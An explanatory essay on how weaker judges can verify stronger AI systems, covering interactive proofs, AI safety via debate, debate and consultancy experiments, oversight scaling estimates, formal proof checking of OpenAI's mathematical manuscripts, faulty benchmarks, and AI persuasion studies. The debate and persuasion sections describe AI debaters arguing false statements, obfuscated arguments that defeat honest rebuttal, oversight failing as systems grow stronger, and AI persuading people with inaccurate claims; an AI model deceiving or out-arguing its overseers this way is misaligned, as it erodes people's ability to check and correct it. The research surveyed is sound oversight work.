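Nobody has proved that finding a solution must be much harder than checking one. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, points out that programs routinely solve such puzzles in practice, although the worst cases remain hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the time needed to solve the worst cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the model's method is faster than exponential but slower than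 polynomial, so it doesn't settle whether P equals NP. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that, as of 7 November, experts had yet to rule on this proof or on a similar one from Anthropic. If either proof is correct, the gap between finding and checking grows more slowly than most computer scientists expected, but neither proof closes it.

### Which achievements people can check this way

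Factoring a number, filling in a sudoku and finding an input that crashes a program all come with short evidence and a fixed procedure for checking it. So does a proof, if someone writes out every step.

Some claims about a problem are easy to check, while others are hard. If a machine finds a 900-kilometre route through twenty cities, anyone can add up the distances, but checking that no shorter route exists is harder. People can therefore confirm that a machine's answer beats every human's without knowing whether it is the best possible. Similarly, a correct solution shows that a puzzle is solvable, but nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would prove every unsolvable puzzle unsolvable.

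Strategy is harder to check because a plan, like a forced win in chess, has to work against every reply. Ten turns with 30 possible replies each produce about 590 trillion sequences. Outside games, nobody can list the possible replies, and nobody can rerun a war to see whether another plan would have won. Judgment, such as knowing whom to promote or when to apologise, often lacks even an agreed standard of success.

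Much useful work lies in between. Tests can show that a program gives the right results in a thousand cases, but the program may still fail in a case nobody thought to test.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A verifier can check more if it is allowed to ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and will get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. Twenty right answers should convince the man that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference.

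In computer science, an interactive proof lets a verifier with limited computing power check a claim by asking random questions of a prover whose power may be unlimited. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever, has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check this way in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computer takes. Examples are deciding whether a puzzle has no solution and whether a player can force a win in many games of limited length.

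The method turns logic into arithmetic. The puzzle "A or B" has three solutions. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula a + b − ab equals 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, so its values over all four combinations add up to 3. We can also put in other numbers, which have no logical meaning but help to catch a lie. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that there are four solutions.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of b, as a formula in a. The true formula is a + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of a, and these add up to 3. The prover needs them to add up to 4, so it sends a false formula, such as 2a + 1.
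2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 7. The false formula gives 15, although the true total is 8, so the prover now has to defend 15.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in b when a is 7. The true one is 7 − 6b. The prover sends b + 7, whose two values, 7 and 8, add up to 15 as required.
4. The verifier picks 5 for b. The prover's formula gives 12, but the original formula gives 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, so the verifier knows that the prover lied.

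The lie goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which a false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so this is very unlikely when there are many numbers to choose from. Larger puzzles produce curves, which can cross more often, but a puzzle with 50 variables takes only 50 rounds, so with a large enough range of numbers the chance of missing a lie is below one in a trillion. A verifier can therefore confirm that a puzzle has no solutions without trying any of the 10^15 combinations.

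This works even if the prover is hostile, a great advantage over relying on an expert's record or honesty. But the prover still has to do an enormous calculation, and the claim has to be exact enough to turn into arithmetic, which nobody can do with the claim that a peace treaty will last.

### Letting two strong minds argue

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, proposes a method that could also work in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. In theory, each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the small point on which they end up disagreeing.

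Suppose one debater claims that there are exactly 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and the other denies it. The first has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, so the second debater disputes one of them. After about 40 rounds of halving, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

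The paper's main theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. Without debate, such a judge could only solve problems in P and check answers to problems in NP. In theory, debate can therefore handle the same class of problems as interactive proof, with an opponent replacing the random questions.

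"Optimal play" is a strong assumption. A debater may know that the total number of primes is wrong without knowing which half contains the mistake. If it disputes the wrong half, it loses even though it was right about the total. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original scheme assumes an honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps. The paper presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

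Arguments in ordinary language have a similar weakness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, identified by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano in 2020, in which a dishonest debater can make a long, complicated argument that the honest one can't rebut simply. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies a fixed procedure correctly, but people often don't.

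### Debate with real judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with a baseline of 60 per cent. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Training the debaters to be more persuasive helped the judges too. But the debaters' advantage was mainly that they had the text, so the experiment didn't show that debate would help a judge who had all the information but couldn't understand it.

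Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried to test a gap in ability instead. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words per turn. The 507 judgments came from people without expertise in these subjects. About half of these people started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

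People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. People who questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the true statement half the time, went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that chance could easily explain. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Group votes weighted by each voter's confidence did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

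AI judges gained much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, partly because judges in the minority gave in whether or not they were right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.

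These experiments compare different judges, but they don't show how accuracy changes as one side gets steadily stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues that examined this in debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The researchers also considered chains in which each system oversees a slightly stronger one. For a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap that separates many human chess players, they estimated success rates of 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 in Mafia, 10.0 for the code and 9.4 in the wargame.

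A single adviser can become less useful to a judge as it becomes more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Since the experimenters told the consultants to defend the wrong answer half the time, agreeing more often made the judges less accurate. A judge who always agreed would have been right half the time.

The best format may also depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants work together to resolve their disagreement. With the same consultants and different judges, cooperation did 6.3 per cent better than debate for the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for two stronger ones. This makes sense, because a judge who can't follow an argument won't gain much from hearing a rebuttal.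 But the result comes from one pair of consultants, so it is only tentative evidence.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics should be the best case for a weak verifier, since checking a complete proof doesn't depend on opinion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model took about 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

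On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection from the same model, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says they came from roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. These cover about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

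A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on its faulty construction. The company also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

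Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. A mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found one paper so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor.

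Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. For results without a Lean proof, the number of failures matters, just as it matters how many people were guessing when one of them got ten right. If a model produced a false proof good enough to fool a referee on only one problem in fifty, it would produce about 80 such proofs across 4,000 problems. The number of failures makes no difference to a complete formal proof, because a computer can check the proof without relying on its author.

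### What a proof checker guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms, provided the checking program works, even if no human has followed the argument. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives an extreme example. The collection includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the day after its release that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and she found much of the paper unclear.

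People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, which nobody has done. They write that above any given number there are two different primes, p and q, for which (p − q)² is at most 4. In ordinary arithmetic this is equivalent to the original claim. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 5 − 101 is 0. The inequality then holds for any two different primes when p is the smaller one, so a short proof will pass the checker without showing anything about primes that are close together.

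A formal proof can also differ from the written proof that people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that OpenAI's Lean code is not a faithful translation of its written Navier–Stokes proof. Some claims in the written proof go beyond what the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but no computer has checked the written proof that mathematicians study.

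The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has a smaller mismatch. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper states, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. The experts examining it include two of the people who first formulated the hypothesis, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether the formal statement captures the hypothesis. Outsiders can't yet check a third result, on the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, because OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it.

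A proof checker doesn't show whether a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers. The list's owner had marked the problems "open" because he personally didn't know of a solution. Lean could have accepted every one of those proofs without showing that they had already been published.

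### When the examiner is wrong

Examiners who set questions with fixed answers can make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to test models. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version that corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Specialists had written the problems, but the difficulty that made them useful also made their errors hard to notice.

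SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix bugs in real software by running tests on their fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, which models failed less often.

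These errors matter more as candidates improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers half the questions correctly will lose about 525 marks, only 25 of them because of the key. A model that answers 990 correctly will lose about 60 marks, about 50 of them because of the key, so most of its apparent mistakes were made by the people who wrote the test.

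Rechecking the questions that strong models fail is a good way to find such errors, but it favours the models because it finds tests that reject correct work and misses tests that accept bad work. Examiners should also recheck some of the answers they marked as correct.

### Being convinced

When judges have no proof to check and no answer key, they may have only their own sense that an argument is convincing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how easily AI can convince people. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's minds by text. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about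 eight hours of paid preparation.

The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it and seen what it would have said in their place. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

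The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader made more inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

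When a judge is convinced of a claim, the odds that it is true change in the same way as when an expert endorses it. If an ordinary speaker convinces 60 per cent of listeners when right and 30 per cent when wrong, being convinced doubles those odds. If a brilliant speaker convinces 90 per cent when right and 81 per cent when wrong, being convinced multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, although the listener may feel just as sure.

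A judge's confidence can still help identify correct judgments. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people made with at least 75 per cent confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 per cent. Those judges had heard two equally capable debaters under the same word limit, so neither side could win by supplying more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side, as most people do when they ask an AI system for advice. Among those the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about lasting influence, but a judge who has to decide at the end of the conversation will do so while the effect is strongest.
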